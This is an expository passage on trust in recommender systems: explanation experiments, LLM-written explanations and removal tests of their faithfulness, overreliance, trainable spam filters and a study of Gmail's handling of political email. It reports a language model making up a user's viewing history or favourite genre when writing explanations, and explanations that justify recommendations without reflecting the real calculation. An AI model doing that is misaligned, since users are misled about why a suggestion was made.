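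In Dominguez and colleagues' statistical model, the display and the algorithm affected trust only through how well people felt they understood the recommendations. The researchers suggest that users may trust only what they understand, but an experiment with music gives a reason to doubt this.

### Trust without explanation

Cheung, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data*, gave listeners no explanations. Thirty adults, 28 of whom were included in the analysis, rated a set of songs and about three months later tried three recommenders. Before each ten-second excerpt, the recommender predicted whether the listener would like or dislike it. The three recommenders were right 80, 50 and 20 per cent of the time, but the listeners were not told this. They rated every excerpt from 1 to 9, and after every tenth one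 they rated their trust in the recommender.

Listeners trusted the 80 per cent recommender most and the 20 per cent recommender least. This difference appeared at the first trust rating, after ten songs, and trust did not change significantly over the remaining 50. The researchers had arranged for every ten songs to include the intended share of correct predictions, so by the first rating listeners had received eight, five or two correct predictions, and the difference was easy to notice.

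The 20 per cent recommender also shows that trust and reliance can differ. Listeners liked half of the songs and disliked half, so anyone who assumed the opposite of each prediction would have been right 80 per cent of the time. A learning model that Cheung and colleagues fitted to the ratings suggests that listeners learned to expect more enjoyment after this recommender's "dislike" predictions than after its "like" predictions. Although it was as informative as the best recommender, listeners trusted it least, because their trust depended on whether the predictions were right rather than on how much they could learn from them.

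The ratings also shifted towards the predictions, as in the earlier study by Cosley and colleagues. A "dislike" prediction lowered ratings by 0.78 points for songs that listeners had liked before, and a "like" prediction raised ratings by 0.55 points for songs they had disliked.

People can therefore form well-calibrated trust without an explanation when they quickly and often see how well a system works. This supports the suggestion that CHIP's users needed reasons less to judge the program because they could see at once whether they liked a picture. Ten songs were enough here, so short exposure is also a less likely cause of the result for trust in CHIP. Trust based on understanding how a program works may still take longer to develop, and participants used CHIP for only one session. The follow-up eight weeks later asked for their opinions again without giving them more experience of the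 program.

Experience alone is a much weaker guide when the differences between recommenders are small. By the usual statistical standards, a listener would need about 1,100 songs from each of two recommenders to tell 80 per cent accuracy from 75 per cent. If a recommender's reason revealed an obvious mistake, the listener could identify the weaker one much sooner.

Cheung's listeners also heard every song, including those the recommender predicted they would dislike. A real music service would leave those songs out, so its users would need other evidence about them, such as a list of what the program has inferred they dislike.

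## Explanations written by language models

CHIP could give reasons because experts had labelled every artwork. A collaborative recommender has no such labels. Its operator can now have a language model write the reasons, but they will read well whether or not they describe what the recommender did. In *From latent factors to language*, researchers at the University of Mons in Belgium tried to reduce the risk of inaccurate explanations by starting from a film recommender whose calculation a person can follow.

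### From ratings to sentences

Many collaborative recommenders condense the ratings into latent factors, which are a few numbers the program learns for each user and each film. To predict a rating, the program multiplies each of the user's numbers by the film's matching number and adds the products. A factor might be −1.7 for Anna and 0.4 for a comedy, and usually nobody can say what it measures.

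The Mons researchers constrained the factors to make them readable. Each factor is a list of ratings from 1 to 5, one per film, so it describes an imaginary viewer, or user type. Each real user is a mixture of types, in shares that add up to 1. This can be written as X ≈ WH, where X holds everyone's ratings, each column of W holds one type's ratings and each column of H holds one user's shares. A user's predicted rating for a film is the average of the types' ratings for it, weighted by the user's shares.

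The researchers trained a model with five types on 3.9 million ratings of 100 films, mostly from MovieLens. They then gave a language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, each type's ratings of all 100 films, with titles and genres, and had it describe the type in at most 100 words. The descriptions included "The Thrill Seeker", with *Terminator* and *Gone Girl* as examples, and "The Thought Provoker", with *Parasite* and *Fight Club*.

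Suppose Anna is a mixture of three of the types, and the recommender is choosing between two films.

| Type | Anna's share | Type's rating of film A | Type's rating of film B | Effect on A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thrill Seeker | 0.5 | 4.6 | 3.6 | +0.50 |
| Thought Provoker | 0.3 | 4.0 | 4.5 | −0.15 |
| Nostalgic Visionary | 0.2 | 2.5 | 3.5 | −0.20 |
| Prediction for Anna | | 4.00 | 3.85 | +0.15 |

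Film A ranks first only because of the Thrill Seeker part of Anna's taste, so "You like high-energy stories" would be a faithful explanation. "You like films that make you think" would be unfaithful, because the Thought Provoker part gives film A four stars but favours film B.

### What the participants thought

The researchers recruited 440 students and staff, who each rated ten films. In the second phase, 326 of them judged three recommendations each. One group saw only the film and its synopsis. The other three groups also saw an explanation of up to two sentences. Depending on the group, the language model wrote it from the user types and the participant's shares (model-based), from films the participant had rated highly (history-based), or from both (combined).

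All four groups gave their opinion of the film. Only the three groups with explanations rated their agreement with seven further statements on a five-point scale.

| What participants rated | p-value | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the film (all four groups) | 0.643 | None |
| I understand why this film was recommended | 0.041 | History-based above model-based |
| I understand broadly how the system works | 0.027 | History-based above model-based |
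| I can make an informed decision | 0.001 | Combined below both others |
| I can tell whether I would like the film | 0.008 | Combined below history-based |
| I am more likely to watch the film | 0.208 | None |
| I trust the system more | 0.078 | None |
| I am satisfied with the explanation | 0.001 | Combined below both others |

The median was 4 out of 5 for every question in every group, and all the significant differences were small or negligible. Only the results for informed decisions and satisfaction would remain significant after a strict correction for testing eight questions. Each person judged three films, and answers from the same person tend to be similar, so the p-values are too low if the tests treated all 978 judgments as independent.

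The experiment cannot show whether explanations raised trust. The full statement about trust began "Thanks to the explanation", so the group without explanations could not answer it, and the trust result compares only the three kinds of explanation. The two statements about deciding well recorded participants' impressions, which before-and-after ratings like Bilgic and Mooney's would have tested.

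Participants rated the history-based explanations higher for showing how the system works, although these were less faithful. The recommender uses a person's ratings to work out the shares, and does not match new films directly to old favourites. Some participants liked seeing films they knew. Many found the model-based explanations so vague that they could have applied to any film or user.

The instructions to the language model may have caused some of this vagueness. They ruled out any mention of the weights, called for "broad trends" and required text that would spark curiosity. The model-based explanations therefore started from the real calculation but left most of it out. They also left out the role of chance, which a complete answer to "why this film?" would have included. To vary its suggestions, the recommender drew three films at random from up to 20 with predicted ratings of at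 least four stars, favouring those with higher predictions.

### Checking whether a stated reason was the real one

The gap between the decision and the explanation is wider with an ordinary ranker, which scores each film and puts the highest first. The operator's software then sends the top film's title, and perhaps some of Anna's favourites, to a language model with an instruction to explain the recommendation. The language model writes an explanation from these facts and from patterns in its training data. It has no access to the ranker's calculation, and no step in the process checks the explanation against that calculation, so the explanation may be no more than a plausible justification.

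Using the same language model to recommend and to explain doesn't solve the problem. Vardi and Sedoc point out that a model's answers can depend on details such as the order of the options, and that its explanations may not reveal this.

One way to test whether an explanation is faithful is to remove the reason it gives and see whether the ranking changes. If we remove the Thrill Seeker from Anna's mixture and scale the other two shares up to 0.6 and 0.4, film A's prediction falls to 3.4 and film B's rises to 4.1, so B overtakes A. If we remove the Thought Provoker instead, film A stays ahead by 4.0 to 3.57. The explanation about high-energy stories therefore passes the test, and the one about films that make you think fails.

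The test also works on a ranker that nobody can interpret, as long as the tester can rerun it with altered input. Cahlik, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) applied it to a neural network trained on MovieLens ratings in *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives*. They deleted films from a user's history until the top recommendation dropped out of the top five, and compared seven methods of choosing which films to delete. On average, the best method needed about 10 deletions and the worst needed 21. With every method, at most 7 per cent of the successful cases needed fewer than three deletions. An explanation that names one film, such as "Because you watched *The Martian*", would therefore seldom pass the test on such a ranker.

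A list of ten or more deleted films is too long to be a useful explanation, so Cahlik and colleagues had three small language models summarise the lists. The models received only release years and genres, so they could not use what they had learned about particular titles in training. The summaries fitted an average of 29 to 52 per cent of the deleted films, depending on the method and the model. A summary should also fit the deleted films better than the rest of the user's history, but the difference averaged only 7 to 22 percentage points.

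The summaries "Drama films from 1960s to 1990s" and "Comedy films from 1980s and 1990s" look equally credible, but only the first was good. It fitted 50 per cent of one user's deleted films and 10 per cent of the others. The second fitted 25 per cent of another user's deleted films and 45 per cent of the others, so it described the films that mattered less.

Removal tests can miss a real reason when several ratings support the same recommendation. If Anna has rated ten thrillers highly, deleting one may change nothing, even if the system recommended a film because of those ratings. The tester has to delete every rating the stated reason covers, then run a comparison that deletes the same number of other ratings, since losing any ten might change the ranking.

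In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) object more generally to using a second model to explain a first. If the second model matched the first completely, the first would already be understandable without it. If the match is incomplete, users can't tell which explanations are wrong, and a third model brought in to explain the mismatch would have the same problem. But most users don't need a complete match. Anna wants the reason for one recommendation, and a removal test can check that reason without a full copy of the ranker. However, the test requires access to the ranker, which she doesn't have.

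People also can't reliably spot an invented reason by reading it. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) used a film recommender that follows a path from a film the user has watched, through a shared feature such as genre, to a new film. The path is the real reason for the recommendation. A language model wrote explanations from different amounts of information, and 216 people rated five kinds of explanation from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including transparency and satisfaction.

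The explanations written from the path alone scored lowest, averaging 3.12. Those written without any facts about the user's tastes or the recommender scored highest, averaging 3.63. The language model's instructions for these gave only the film's title, a note that the reader was a layperson and the aim of making the system more transparent. Without facts about the user, the model tended to make up a viewing history or a favourite genre.

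Two features of the study may have exaggerated the difference. Participants judged recommendations made for other people, and Anna would probably notice if an explanation made up her own history. Longer explanations also tended to score higher, and the ones written from the path were only about a sentence long. Even so, ratings like these are a poor way to choose between faithful and invented explanations.

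### Answers that disclose their sources

*Trust Me on This* tested explanations on a different type of system, retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes an answer from documents found by a search. The researchers prepared a better and a worse answer to each of 30 questions. The better answers drew on relevant documents and covered several aspects of the topic. The worse ones either covered a single aspect or came from the language model without any documents.

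Twenty-one crowd workers made 300 comparisons. Each time, they reported which of two answers they trusted more, then judged the same pair again with explanations added. The explanations listed supporting passages, linked each claim to a source, or stated whether the answer covered the topic broadly. Explanations for the worse answers accurately described the weakness, for example that the answer had "no traceable origin".

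Without explanations, workers trusted the better answer more in 84 of the 300 comparisons. With explanations, they did so in 165. In 69 cases they switched from the worse answer to the better one. Links between claims and sources accounted for 27 of these switches, lists of passages for 23 and notes on coverage for 19.

However, in 135 comparisons workers still did not favour the better answer after reading the explanations. Their comments suggest that they often preferred a worse answer because it was clearer or gave practical advice, and that specific examples made answers seem trustworthy whether or not they were accurate. Workers disliked broad coverage when it strayed from the question. Some relied on their own knowledge and disregarded the explanations.

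The gain from 84 to 165 is probably larger than an ordinary product would achieve, because the researchers had defined quality largely by sourcing and coverage, and workers could read in the explanations which answer had them. An answer without sources can still be correct. No group judged the pairs twice without explanations, so the study can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of a second look. Six of the workers completed 60 per cent of the tasks, so the results depend heavily on a few people.

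The result only partly applies to recommenders. A suggested film has no source documents, and its quality depends on who watches it. Users also seldom see a good and a bad suggestion side by side with the difference labelled. But a recommender could disclose its own weaknesses, such as "This prediction uses only three ratings". The study gives some reason to expect that such disclosures would help users judge how much to trust a suggestion, provided they are true and appear only where they apply.

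### Overreliance, caused or reduced

Language models rarely explain weak answers truthfully. Most produce a fluent reason for a wrong output as readily as for a right one. Afroogh and colleagues argue that explanations therefore increase overreliance. They quote an earlier experiment's conclusion that people take explanations as "a general signal of competence" and don't assess the content of each one. If so, adding explanations raises trust in wrong outputs as well as right ones. In that experiment, when the system was wrong, people did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

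Afroogh and colleagues also cite research in which explanations from language models made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, and other research in which people trusted empty explanations about as much as real ones. In a third example, among 457 clinicians, advice from a biased program with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. This is weaker evidence because it shows that the explanations did not protect the clinicians from bad advice, but not that they made the advice more harmful.

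Suppose a system gives the right advice in 80 of 100 cases. A good decision means following right advice or rejecting wrong advice.

| Explanation | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 66 |
| Equally convincing every time | 68 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 73 |
| Less convincing when the advice is wrong | 68 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 84 |

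The explanation that is equally convincing every time raises overreliance from half of the cases where the system is wrong to three quarters. It still increases the total number of good decisions, because the system is usually right and people had been rejecting much of its good advice. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the harm a mistake does, which is small for a film and may be large for a diagnosis. Measuring only how often people followed the advice would make the second row (83 times) look better than the third (72 times), although the third has more good decisions.

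The best-supported way to reduce overreliance is to combine explanations with features that make people think. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested such features, called cognitive forcing functions, which prompt people to reason about a decision instead of just accepting the advice. For example, a program might ask the user why its recommendation could be wrong. These features reduced overreliance significantly compared with just showing explanations, so the study is stronger evidence for cognitive forcing than for explanation.

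The form of the prompt matters too. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several kinds of prompt on people writing with AI assistance. People whose prompts concerned assumptions overlooked errors least often, and those with what-if prompts most often. The difference between these two groups was significant but modest, and no other pair differed significantly.

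The effect of explanations without forcing depends on their content. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes research in which longer explanations made people more confident in a system's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It contrasts this with research in which people became better at deciding when to leave a task to a program after seeing explanations of how its reasoning differed from a person's. The shift towards better answers in *Trust Me on This* is consistent with this, though that study measured trust, not whether anyone acted on a wrong answer.

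An explanation can reduce overreliance if its content differs visibly between good and bad outputs and people take that difference into account. It is likely to increase overreliance if it sounds the same for both, or if people notice only that a reason is present. The Mons explanations probably sounded the same for both, because the same instructions about tone applied to every film and did not call for a warning when a prediction was uncertain. The study did not measure overreliance, which would have required recommendations that the researchers knew to be poor.

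Designers who rely on user ratings may also choose the wrong explanations. *To Trust or to Think* found a trade-off between how much people trusted and liked a design and how well they performed with it. It also found that cognitive forcing mainly helped people who enjoy demanding thought. Participants in the study by Wardatzky and colleagues rated explanations higher when they were longer and when they were harder to read. A site that chose its explanations by such ratings could end up with long, fluent texts that make its mistakes harder to catch.

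## Trainable spam filters in two workplaces

A Bayesian spam filter's calculation is short enough to print beside the message, so no second program is needed to explain it. A language model that explains a ranker's choice, by contrast, usually has no access to the ranker's calculation. Several of the researchers who tested the art recommender CHIP also studied people who used Bayesian spam filters every day at work. They found their filters very useful but trusted them only moderately, and some did not know that a filter was running.

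### How the filter scores a message

The programmer Paul Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, described a version simple enough to work through by hand. Take the user from the first section, who has marked 40 messages as spam and kept 200. "Refinance" occurs in 15 of the spam messages, a rate of 0.375, and in one of the kept messages, a rate of 0.005. Graham doubles the count for kept mail, because hiding a wanted message does more harm than letting spam through, so the second rate becomes 0.01. The word's spam probability is the spam rate divided by the sum of the two rates:

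0.375 / (0.375 + 0.01) = 0.974

Now suppose the user's bank adviser writes to arrange an appointment, and the message contains three telling words.

| Word | Spam with the word (of 40) | Kept mail with the word (of 200) | Spam probability | Probability after one correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "refinance" | 15 | 1 | 0.974 | 0.950 |
| "offer" | 8 | 10 | 0.667 | 0.646 |
| "meeting" | 2 | 20 | 0.200 | 0.193 |
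| Whole message | | | 0.95 | 0.89 |

To score the message, the filter multiplies the three probabilities, which gives 0.130. It also multiplies their complements (0.026, 0.333 and 0.800), which gives 0.007. The score is the first product divided by the sum of both:

0.130 / (0.130 + 0.007) = 0.95

Graham treats anything above 0.9 as spam. Thunderbird, the email program in the workplace study, later used an equivalent default threshold of 90 out of 100, according to MozillaZine's *Junk Mail Controls*. The adviser's message therefore goes to the junk folder.

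The user finds it there and marks it as wanted. The filter now has 201 kept messages, and each of the three words appears in one more of them. The new score is 0.89, so the same message would reach the inbox. Most of the change comes from "refinance", because this message doubled the number of kept messages that contain it. The count for "meeting" rose only from 20 to 21, so its probability hardly changed.

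Graham prefers this method to filters that add up points because, he argues, a probability has a clear meaning and a point doesn't. This is only partly true of his own filter's scores. The multiplication treats each word as separate evidence, but "refinance" and "mortgage" often occur together, so the filter counts much the same evidence twice when a message contains both. Scores therefore tend towards 0 or 1, and Graham notes that few fall in the middle. Doubling the kept counts distorts the scores further. A score of 0.95 is good enough for sorting mail, but a user who took it to mean "right 95 times in 100" could be badly wrong.

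### Naming the words behind a decision

The filter could show the user an explanation such as "Moved to Junk mainly because of 'refinance'. 'Meeting' counted in its favour." This explanation would be faithful, since the filter calculates the score only from the words and their probabilities. It also passes the removal test from the previous section. Without "refinance", the adviser's message would have scored 0.33 and reached the inbox, whereas removing "offer" would have left the score just over 0.90 and the message in the junk folder.

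Graham prints such lists for several of his own messages, using the 15 words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5. One unusual spam message scored 0.9027. "Madam" and "promotion", at 0.99 each, raised the score, while "shortest" and "sorry", at 0.05 and 0.08, lowered it. The list also let him spot a mistake. "Enter" had a probability of 0.91 because it usually appeared in unsubscribe instructions, but its use in this message was innocent.

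However, a faithful list may still mean little to the reader. The 15 words from another message included "qvp0045", "mx-05" and "7c266675". One of the best signs of spam in Graham's mail was "ff0000", the code for bright red text on a web page. His later filter, described in *Better Bayesian Filtering*, distinguishes words by where they occur, so that "free" has a spam probability of 98 per cent in the subject line and 65 per cent in the body. A designer would have to translate some of these entries, for example "ff0000" into "uses bright red text", but this is still far easier than explaining the ranker behind a video feed.

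### Useful filters that people only half trusted

*Awareness, Training and Trust in Interaction with Adaptive Spam Filters* (Cramer, Evers and colleagues, 2009) reports on 43 people at two research organisations. Twelve used Thunderbird's trainable Bayesian filter, 19 used a filter on the organisation's mail server, and 12 used both. The server filter gave each message points according to fixed rules and added a warning to the subject line if the total was high enough. Users could not correct its mistakes, though they could add their own rules.

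The researchers visited each participant for 30 to 90 minutes. They had asked participants not to open their email earlier that day, so that the researchers could watch them go through it as usual. They noted the filter settings, then asked participants how they thought the filter worked and why they did or did not train it. Participants then completed a questionnaire, answering on a scale from 0 to 6.

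| Average rating (0 to 6) | The filter | Training the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 5.31 | 4.85 |
| Ease of use | 4.52 | 4.53 |
| Attitude | 5.69 | 5.09 |
| Trust | 3.15 | 4.26 |

A person could reasonably rate a filter higher for usefulness than for trust. A filter that catches most spam saves time even if it makes regular mistakes. But one of the trust statements was that the filter correctly distinguishes spam from other mail, and someone who has seen it fail has good reason to choose the middle of the scale. The paper doesn't report how often the filters were wrong, so we can't judge whether 3.15 was the right amount of trust.

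Trust was also not significantly related to how much people let the filter do. Fifteen people let it only label suspect messages, 22 let it move them to another folder, and four let it delete them. With only four people in the last group, the study could easily have missed a modest relationship. People who gave the filter more freedom did rate it as more useful and easier to use, and had a more positive attitude towards it. Their higher ratings of usefulness may be a result of the setting they chose, since a filter that removes spam from the inbox saves more time than one that only labels it.

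Two people who trust a filter equally might have good reason to choose different settings. Suppose both believe that it wrongly catches one wanted message in 500. Each receives 18 wanted messages and 26 pieces of spam a day, the averages in the study, and needs two seconds to check each piece of spam. The filter will catch a wanted message about every 28 days, and checking the spam over that time takes about 24 minutes. Letting the filter delete spam unread is worthwhile only for someone who would rather lose one wanted message than spend those 24 minutes.

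*User Interaction with User-Adaptive Information Filters*, an earlier report by Cramer, Evers and colleagues (2007), describes only one participant who let the filter delete everything it marked as spam. Losing a legitimate email mattered little to him because he reasoned that anyone with something really important to tell him would get in touch again. Participants who received email from new clients could not risk losing a message. The amount of spam matters too. One participant received 270 spam messages a day, which would take more than four hours to check over the same 28 days. Cramer and colleagues noticed that the people who let their filters delete mail seemed to receive the most spam.

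### What training changed

People who trained their filter trusted the training more than those who did not, with median ratings of 5 and 3.5. But they were no more willing to let the filter move or delete mail. Users of the trainable filter and users of the server filter did not differ significantly in how useful or dependable they found their filter, although the groups were small.

In interviews, people said that training the filter had increased their trust in it because they could see it improve. But they may instead have trained the filter because they already trusted it, since someone who doubts that training works has little reason to spend time on it. The researchers visited each person only once, so they could not compare a person's trust before and after training.

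The group sizes behind the two medians are also uncertain. The paper compares 25 people who trained with 22 who did not, a total of 47, but the study had only 43 participants. The 2007 report gives almost the same average ratings for 48 participants and appears to describe the same study, so the comparison may include people whom the researchers later left out. The test result does not fit either total. With groups of 25 and 22, the reported statistic would give a p-value of about 0.0004, but the paper gives 0.036, which would fit two groups of about 19. Perhaps some people skipped the questions on training. The test was also one-tailed, and the usual two-tailed test would give about 0.07, above the conventional limit of 0.05. The difference in trust is plausible, but these problems weaken the evidence for it.

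In the 2007 report, Cramer and colleagues conclude that training the filter mostly took effort without benefiting people, because they kept checking its work. The evidence does not fully support this conclusion. People who check every label still benefit if fewer labels are wrong, and the study measured neither the filters' accuracy nor the time people spent on their mail.

### Filters that people did not know about

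Everyone with the server filter knew it was active, but 29 per cent of those with an active Thunderbird filter did not know theirs was, which would be seven of the 24 people listed as using it. Thunderbird put an icon beside each suspect message in the list and a warning above the text when the user opened it. The server filter put its warning in the subject line, where people read it along with the subject. Cramer and colleagues conclude that this worked better than an icon.

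The filters differed in other ways that could have contributed. An untrained Bayesian filter catches nothing, so users see no effect. In its 2006 instructions, Mozilla, the organisation behind Thunderbird, told users not to worry if the feature seemed to do nothing at first. Most people would probably do worse than these participants, since 28 of the 43 worked in fields related to computer science.

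Some people who had noticed the controls mistook the junk button for a delete button and used it to clear out wanted mail they had finished with. Suppose the user in the example gets rid of 30 old meeting notices this way, none of which she had marked before. The filter now has 70 examples of spam, 32 of which contain "meeting". The word's spam probability rises from 0.20 to 0.70, so its presence now makes a message more likely to be filtered out, when it used to make that less likely. She would have no reason to connect this change with her tidying.

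Another participant knew that the filter could learn but did not realise that it learned from marked messages. The participant had found a menu for writing rules and entered "Viagra", "V-I-A-G-R-A" and other spellings one at a time, wondering why the program was so hard to use.

Participants often described settings different from the ones the researchers found on their computers. Some worried that there were "invisible filters" they didn't know about, which were deleting messages before they could do anything about it. If a colleague's message does not arrive, the recipient cannot tell whether a filter deleted it or the colleague never wrote. Mozilla's instructions describe a log of the messages its filter had marked, but that log would not include messages deleted by other filters. Cramer and colleagues recommend giving users an overview of all filtering.

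### Why borderline messages teach the most

Some participants trained their filter carefully but deliberately left out spam that looked very much like mail they wanted, because they did not want to "confuse the filter". Cramer and colleagues point out the irony that the filter could learn most from these messages.

Marking a message that the filter already classifies correctly by a wide margin teaches it very little. If the user marks one more piece of spam containing "refinance", the word's spam probability rises from 0.974 to 0.975. Marking a borderline message changes the probabilities of words that the filter is wrong about or has little evidence for. Suppose the user receives both genuine conference invitations and sham ones, which charge academics to speak at worthless events. "Keynote" has occurred in six kept messages and no spam, so the filter gives it the lowest probability that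 Graham allows, 0.01, and the sham invitations get through as a result. If she marks one of them as junk, the probability rises to 0.29.

The next few corrections show that the participants' worry was still reasonable. This example assumes that the sham invitations also advertise that a journal has "indexed" the conference, that the word "indexed" never appears in her other mail, and that the remaining words are neutral.

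| What the user has marked | "keynote" | "indexed" | Score of a sham invitation | Score of a genuine one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither kind | 0.01 | Too rare to count | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Five sham invitations as junk | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Also ten new genuine ones as wanted | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.42 |

After training on five sham invitations, the filter can recognise them, but it also treats "keynote" as evidence of spam. A genuine invitation still scores below the threshold of 0.9, though one more suspicious word, such as "offer", would bring it closer. Marking the genuine invitations as wanted makes them somewhat less likely to be filtered out, and the filter can then use "indexed" to tell the two kinds apart. The user therefore needs to mark examples of both kinds, because the filter can't learn what distinguishes the sham invitations if she leaves them out.

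Cramer and colleagues suggest something similar. A program could let the user point out wanted messages that she fears it will catch because of her correction. A list of the words it treats as signs of spam would also help, because she could see that "keynote" had become one of them before she lost an invitation.

### Correcting examples or editing the rules

Research on news filters gives reasons for caution about letting users change the words as well as see them. Waern (2004), in *User Involvement in Automatic Filtering*, studied people who could see and alter the interest profile a program had learned about them. *Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems* (Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues, 2007) reports that users in Waern's study could improve a poor or incomplete profile but typically made a good one worse.

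An earlier paper by Rudström and Waern, *Can readers understand their profiles?*, found that a profile set up by the user at the start improved the filtering, even after the program had learned from feedback. Changes users made to learned profiles did not improve the filtering. Users' ratings of the profiles did not correlate with how well the profiles worked, so users could not reliably tell which ones needed changing.

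Waern's participants did not see the effect of an edit until the next batch of news arrived. Ahn and colleagues thought that immediate results would help people learn from their mistakes, so they built a news site that reordered its articles after every change. Ten graduate students each researched one topic with a version that let them add and remove keywords in their profile, and another with a version that did not. The editable version gave worse recommendations. Of the articles students collected with it, 75 per cent were relevant, compared with 87 per cent for the other version.

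The student who made the most edits, 16, had the worst recommendations, with only 30 per cent of the top 20 articles relevant, compared with 100 per cent for a student who made no edits. Poor recommendations may have prompted some of the edits, since the first student's list was already bad early in the session. This does not explain the difference between the two versions, although with ten students, one or two people can affect the averages a great deal. According to the paper's abstract, people trusted the editable system more, but the students' average confidence in the system's ability to find useful information was 3.75 out of 5 for both versions.

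Anyone can mark a message, because she only has to know whether she wanted it. To edit a keyword, she has to predict how the change will affect hundreds of other items. The participant who typed in every spelling of "Viagra" took on this task, which even an expert with more preparation may do badly. Graham spent about six months writing rules by hand and found that stricter rules wrongly caught more wanted mail. When he switched to counting words, his program found signs of spam that he would not have thought of, such as the HTML code for red.

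This suggests that a filter should show users the words that most influenced a decision and let them correct it with examples. However, the evidence comes from news, where a profile has to follow changing interests. In spam filtering, some simple rules are safe because users can easily predict their effects. For example, Thunderbird lets users exempt everyone in their address book from being marked as junk.

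### Filters run by the email provider

Thunderbird still works much as it did in the study. Mozilla's *Thunderbird and Junk / Spam Messages* describes a Bayesian filter that is on by default and needs regular training with both wanted and unwanted mail. It warns that deleting a message does not train the filter and advises users to check the junk folder daily or weekly. It also says that the program does not show which messages users have already marked as wanted, so they have difficulty keeping track of their training.

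Most people now depend on a filter that their email provider runs for all its users, as Google does for Gmail. It learns from reports across a vast number of accounts, so it can recognise a new fraud before a user has seen it, and new customers get protection without having to train the filter themselves. It also weighs evidence beyond the words of the message, such as the sender's past behaviour and whether the message came from the address it shows.

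The user gives up some control in return. In the worked example, one correction was enough to move the adviser's message to the inbox. With a central filter, her correction is one report among millions, and she usually cannot tell how much it will affect her own mail. The filter's decisions are also harder to explain, because there is no short table of her own word counts to show her. The provider has a reason to keep the details secret, since spammers could use them to rewrite their messages. Graham thought separate counts for each user would reduce this danger, because a spammer who learned to beat one person's filter could not be sure of beating another's.

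Two filters may also act on the same message. Thunderbird has a setting that makes it accept an outside filter's classifications, and a user who turns it on may not know which filter put a message in the junk folder. Providers also refuse some messages before delivering them to any folder, so a user will not find those messages even if she checks her junk folder every day. The participants who feared invisible filters were right that this can happen.

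## Gmail and American political email, 2020 to 2026

Gmail runs one central spam filter for a large share of American voters, and Google does not publish how it works. Campaigns raise much of their money by email, so they notice when fewer people open it. Several advocacy groups saw their open rates fall in early 2018. The Markup (2020) examined figures from three of them and from the petition site Change.org, and found that open rates among Gmail subscribers had fallen by at least 47 per cent relative to other subscribers. The groups could not tell why. Since 2022 the loudest complaints have come from Republicans, who say that Gmail hides their mail and delivers the Democrats'. Google denies that party affects how it filters mail.

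### The study of the 2020 election

Both sides cite *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (Iqbal, Khan and colleagues, 2022), a study by four computer scientists at North Carolina State University. The researchers opened 102 new email accounts, 34 each on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. They signed the accounts up for mail from Joe Biden, Donald Trump, 78 Senate candidates and 156 House candidates, and collected 318,108 messages between July and November 2020. On each service they left 22 accounts untouched to see what the filter did without user input.

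| Service | Democratic mail marked as spam | Republican mail marked as spam | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 8.2% | 67.6% | 59.4, against Republicans |
| Outlook | 95.8% | 75.4% | 20.4, against Democrats |
| Yahoo | Higher | Lower | 14.2, against Democrats |

Each service treated its 22 accounts similarly, regardless of the age, sex and ethnicity the researchers had assigned to the account holders. Gmail marked a growing share of Republican mail as spam as the election approached, while the share of Democratic mail it marked as spam stayed below 15 per cent.

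These figures show how much mail each filter marked as spam, not how often it was wrong. Google defines spam as mail that the user does not want, and the test accounts had no real users to want or reject anything. If real recipients wanted 70 per cent of one party's messages and 50 per cent of the other's, a filter that made no mistakes would hide 30 per cent of the first party's and 50 per cent of the second's, a gap of 20 points. If spam instead means mail that nobody asked for, every message in the spam folder was a false positive, because the researchers had signed up for all of it. By that standard, Outlook had the worst filter of the three for both parties.

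The researchers also tested whether users could correct the filters. On each service, four accounts opened every message, four regularly moved everything in the inbox to the spam folder, and four moved everything in the spam folder to the inbox. Opening messages changed almost nothing on any service, but moving them in either direction had large effects on Gmail.

| What the Gmail accounts did | Democratic mail marked as spam | Republican mail marked as spam | Gap in points |
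|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.2% | 67.6% | 59.4 |
| Moved inbox mail to spam | 54.2% | 83.9% | 29.7 |
| Moved spam to the inbox | 0% | 5.3% | 5.3 |

Marking the mail as spam halved the gap between the parties' spam rates, but only because the Democratic rate had more room to rise. More of both parties' mail went to spam as a result. Moving mail from the spam folder to the inbox almost closed the gap. Outlook and Yahoo barely responded when users did this, so Gmail was the easiest of the three to correct. But users can move mail out of the spam folder only if they check that folder, which Iqbal and colleagues note people seldom do.

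Because Republican and Democratic emails might also differ in ways unrelated to party, the researchers paired each message with a similar one from the other party. One comparison matched ten features of form, such as length, capital letters and the number of links. Six others matched words typical of particular topics. Gmail's gap stayed above 40 points in all seven comparisons, and the researchers concluded that the sender's party appeared to play some role.

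That conclusion is stronger than the matching supports. Iqbal and colleagues counted the links in each message but did not match messages on where the links led, how many people had complained about the sender, or how the sender had obtained its addresses. They also left out the servers that sent the mail. Four large mailing companies handled over 80 per cent of each party's messages, and the researchers thought it highly unlikely that a filter would penalise mail for coming from companies of that size. But a provider can keep a record on a campaign's own web domain as well as on the company that mails for it. If the parties' mailing habits differed, the filter's response to those differences could have produced the same gap. The researchers suggest that filters may have learned from voters who marked certain campaigns' mail as spam, and say they have no reason to believe any provider created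 the gaps deliberately.

### How each side used the figures

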